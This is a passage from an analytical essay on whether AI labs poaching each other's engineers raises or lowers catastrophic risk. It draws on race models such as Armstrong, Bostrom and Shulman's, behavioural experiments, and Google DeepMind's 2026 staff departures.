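The calculation leaves out catastrophes that take several labs' systems to cause, and smaller harms such as those from chatbots and agents. It also assumes that losing the builder doesn't change how careful B is.

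### How a lead affects safety

A classic model of an AI race drops that assumption by letting each lab's safety depend on its rivals. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams competing to build the first true AI:

1. Each team has a level of capability, which the model draws at random between zero and some maximum.
2. Each team chooses its safety, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
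3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI.
4. If the winner's safety is s, the AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus its *enmity* if another team's AI works. Enmity measures how much the team minds losing. At 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

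When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader can set its safety as high as its margin over the second team divided by enmity, up to 1. Suppose the margin is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5. To beat a leader with safety s, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just below s − 0.2, so winning would be worth about s − 0.2, while letting the leader win would be worth 0.5s. The second team prefers to lose as long as s is no more than 0.4, so the leader chooses 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%.

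Suppose the leader hires a builder from the second team who adds 0.05 to a team's capability. If the second team can't replace the builder, the margin grows to 0.3, the leader's safety rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. If the second team finds an equally good replacement, the margin is 0.25 and the chance of disaster is 50%. If the second team instead hires a similar builder from the leader, and the leader doesn't replace them, the margin shrinks to 0.1 and the chance of disaster is 80%.

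This model supports concentrating talent in whichever lab is ahead. In the model, a closer race makes everyone less safe, so a careful lab in second place has no reason to hire from the leader unless the hires carry it into a clear lead. The model also assumes that all the teams have the same preferences and behave differently only because of their positions. Someone who believes in the race to the top would reply that labs differ in how much they care about safety.

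More talent at the leader also fails to help in several situations:

- **The lead is already big enough.** Once the margin exceeds enmity, the leader chooses complete safety, and a larger lead adds nothing.
- **The leader doesn't use its lead for safety.** Teams in the model always do this when it pays, but a real lab might use the time to build an even stronger model. Anthropic's delay to its Mythos-class models is an example of a lab giving up much of a lead for caution.
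- **The recruits change the leader's preferences.** The model has no way for newcomers to make a team care less about disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues also simplify the race. Their model has one winner, only the winner's precautions matter, and each team picks its level of safety once. More safety always slows a team down, although in practice safety work sometimes produces a better product. Every team knows how its choices affect the chance of disaster, which no AI lab does.

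Their most surprising result is that the race is safest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, because nobody can then see how close the competition is. Recruits often know how far their old employer has got, so hiring between labs could also increase the danger by spreading this information. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a different conclusion, using a model in which two firms watch each other and change speed in response. If firms can hide what they have built until they release it, each can gain a bigger lead before the other responds, which makes it harder for both to hold back. Real labs do watch one another and adjust, so the later model is probably the better guide on this point.

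A bigger lead could also make the rival more reckless. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which 338 people, in pairs, repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Safe development moved them one step forward. Unsafe development moved them one and a half steps and paid more, but raised their own risk of a setback. People were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. Those who were behind also tended to take more risks, although this was statistically significant in only some versions of the analysis. These comparisons were not planned in advance, and participants risked only their own winnings.

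If a lab behaves this way after losing a builder, its risk rises as its chance of winning falls. In the worked example, if B also starts with a 30% chance of building the decisive system, a rise of about 0.7 points in its risk would cancel the benefit of the hire.

In the experiment, participants' appetite for risk, which the researchers measured with a separate task, did not predict how often they chose unsafe development. That fits the view that competition matters more than who is doing the building. However, a short game among strangers leaves out most of the ways a risk-tolerant person could influence a company.

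### When every lab thinks it is the careful one

The argument so far assumes that lab A is safer than lab B, but B may believe that it is the safer one. Anthropic has described its place at the frontier as a "calculated bet", in a passage quoted by Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. Any lab that considers itself the responsible one can say the same, and Shaya Zarkesh's letter describes how strong that belief can become.

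Hiring can create the same trap that the two founders faced in the earlier example, where each put their own lab's risk at 10% and the other's at 20%. Suppose their labs each have a 30% chance of building the decisive system. Each hires a builder from the other, expecting to take 2 points of that chance from the other lab while its own risk rises by 0.3 points. By its own figures, each lab's hire cuts the total risk by about 0.1 points. But after both hires, each lab still has a 30% chance and both are more dangerous, so the total risk has risen by 0.18 points, whichever lab was safer to begin with.

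*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls a similar problem the "Saviour's Trap". Its preliminary analysis suggests that the trap can arise without anyone being deluded. Labs that invest different amounts in safety research would differ in how dangerous their AI was, so the safer ones would have a sincere reason to want to win.

Aggressive hiring also speeds up AI development, both at the lab doing the hiring and at its competitors. Another Lawfare article argues that racing ahead often helps competitors, because they quickly copy and reverse-engineer AI advances.

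Defenders of the hires can reasonably reply that one lab may be safer than the other, even if both claim to be. If the safer lab stops recruiting strong builders out of modesty, the other lab can hire them. Outsiders can also compare labs by their incidents, their published tests and what they have held back. A lab could guard against flattering itself by using an outside evaluator's estimate of the two risks instead of its own. There is good reason to doubt a case for a hire that works only with the lab's own figures.

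A strong lab might also use its position to slow the race. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. According to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, rivals in this model should slow down if one company can credibly commit to caution. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner in the model, but it may also make AGI safer when there are few firms, because they spend some of the extra resources on safety. If skilled staff count as a resource, the same hire could help when few labs are racing but do harm when many are.

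Gan is less optimistic about what one lab can achieve. Whether rivals slow down in Gan's model depends on how much winning is worth compared with what every surviving lab keeps anyway. In the main example, rivals ignore a small slowdown by one lab and only partly match a large one. A rule binding all three labs would stretch the most dangerous period from 18 months to 69. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, requires safety audits but does not limit speed, so it is not such a rule.

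Gan's common rule limits the share of computing power that each lab spends on making models more capable. Labs under such a rule might compete even harder for builders, since a better engineer gets more out of the same chips. To slow the race, a rule would therefore also need to limit what labs build.

### Whether losing staff has slowed a rival

The departures from Google DeepMind in summer 2026 are the best recent test of whether a lab slows down when rivals hire its famous staff. Within days of Shazeer's announcement in June, John Jumper said he was leaving for Anthropic. Jumper shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Kahn reported that Google's shares fell by more than 5% the following Monday. Two other AlphaFold researchers, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, also went to Anthropic.

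Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed three release deadlines by August, according to *Behind the exit of DeepMind’s CEO* (Nolan, 2026). Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that the cause was the company's failure to prioritise coding, and none is reported to have blamed the departures. Since the model was due in June, its problems had probably begun before Shazeer left. The delays may also have helped cause the departures, if people left because the lab was already struggling.

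Google eventually cancelled Gemini 3.5 Pro but recovered quickly. On September 30, a little over three months after Shazeer's announcement, it unveiled Gemini 4 Argon to a small group of cybersecurity partners (Mills, 2026, *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*). Argon beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, according to The News International's *Google launches Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model* (2026). Google made Argon generally available on October 13.

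Losing one of Gemini's leaders and a Nobel laureate therefore didn't keep Google from the frontier for long. Argon might have arrived earlier, or been better, if they had stayed. But Google has enormous computing power and many other researchers, so it could absorb losses that might ruin a startup. For a rival of Google's size, the d in the calculation may be much smaller than one would expect from the fame of the departing staff. Hiring Jumper also moved little obvious risk, since he was best known for work on proteins and not for releasing products with few checks.

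Evidence from other industries suggests that a company can benefit when its staff leave. Kaiser, Kongsted and Roende (2014), in *Does the Mobility of R&D Labor Increase Innovation?*, studied every Danish firm active in research and development between 1999 and 2004. Firms patented more after hiring research workers, especially from companies that already held patents. The workers' former employers also patented more if the workers had gone to another patenting firm, and the combined output of the old and new employers rose. ESMT Berlin's *How mobility of R&D workers opens new avenues* suggests that this happens because people who move create a useful link between the two companies, although the old employer also has to find replacements and may lose important knowledge.

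The effect may be weaker among AI labs, because they guard their methods closely and patents are a rough measure of progress. But if it holds at all, a careful lab that hires a rival's builders may speed up both companies. In the worked example, d would then be smaller and c larger than the lab expects, and the hire could raise total risk even if the builder did nothing wrong after joining.
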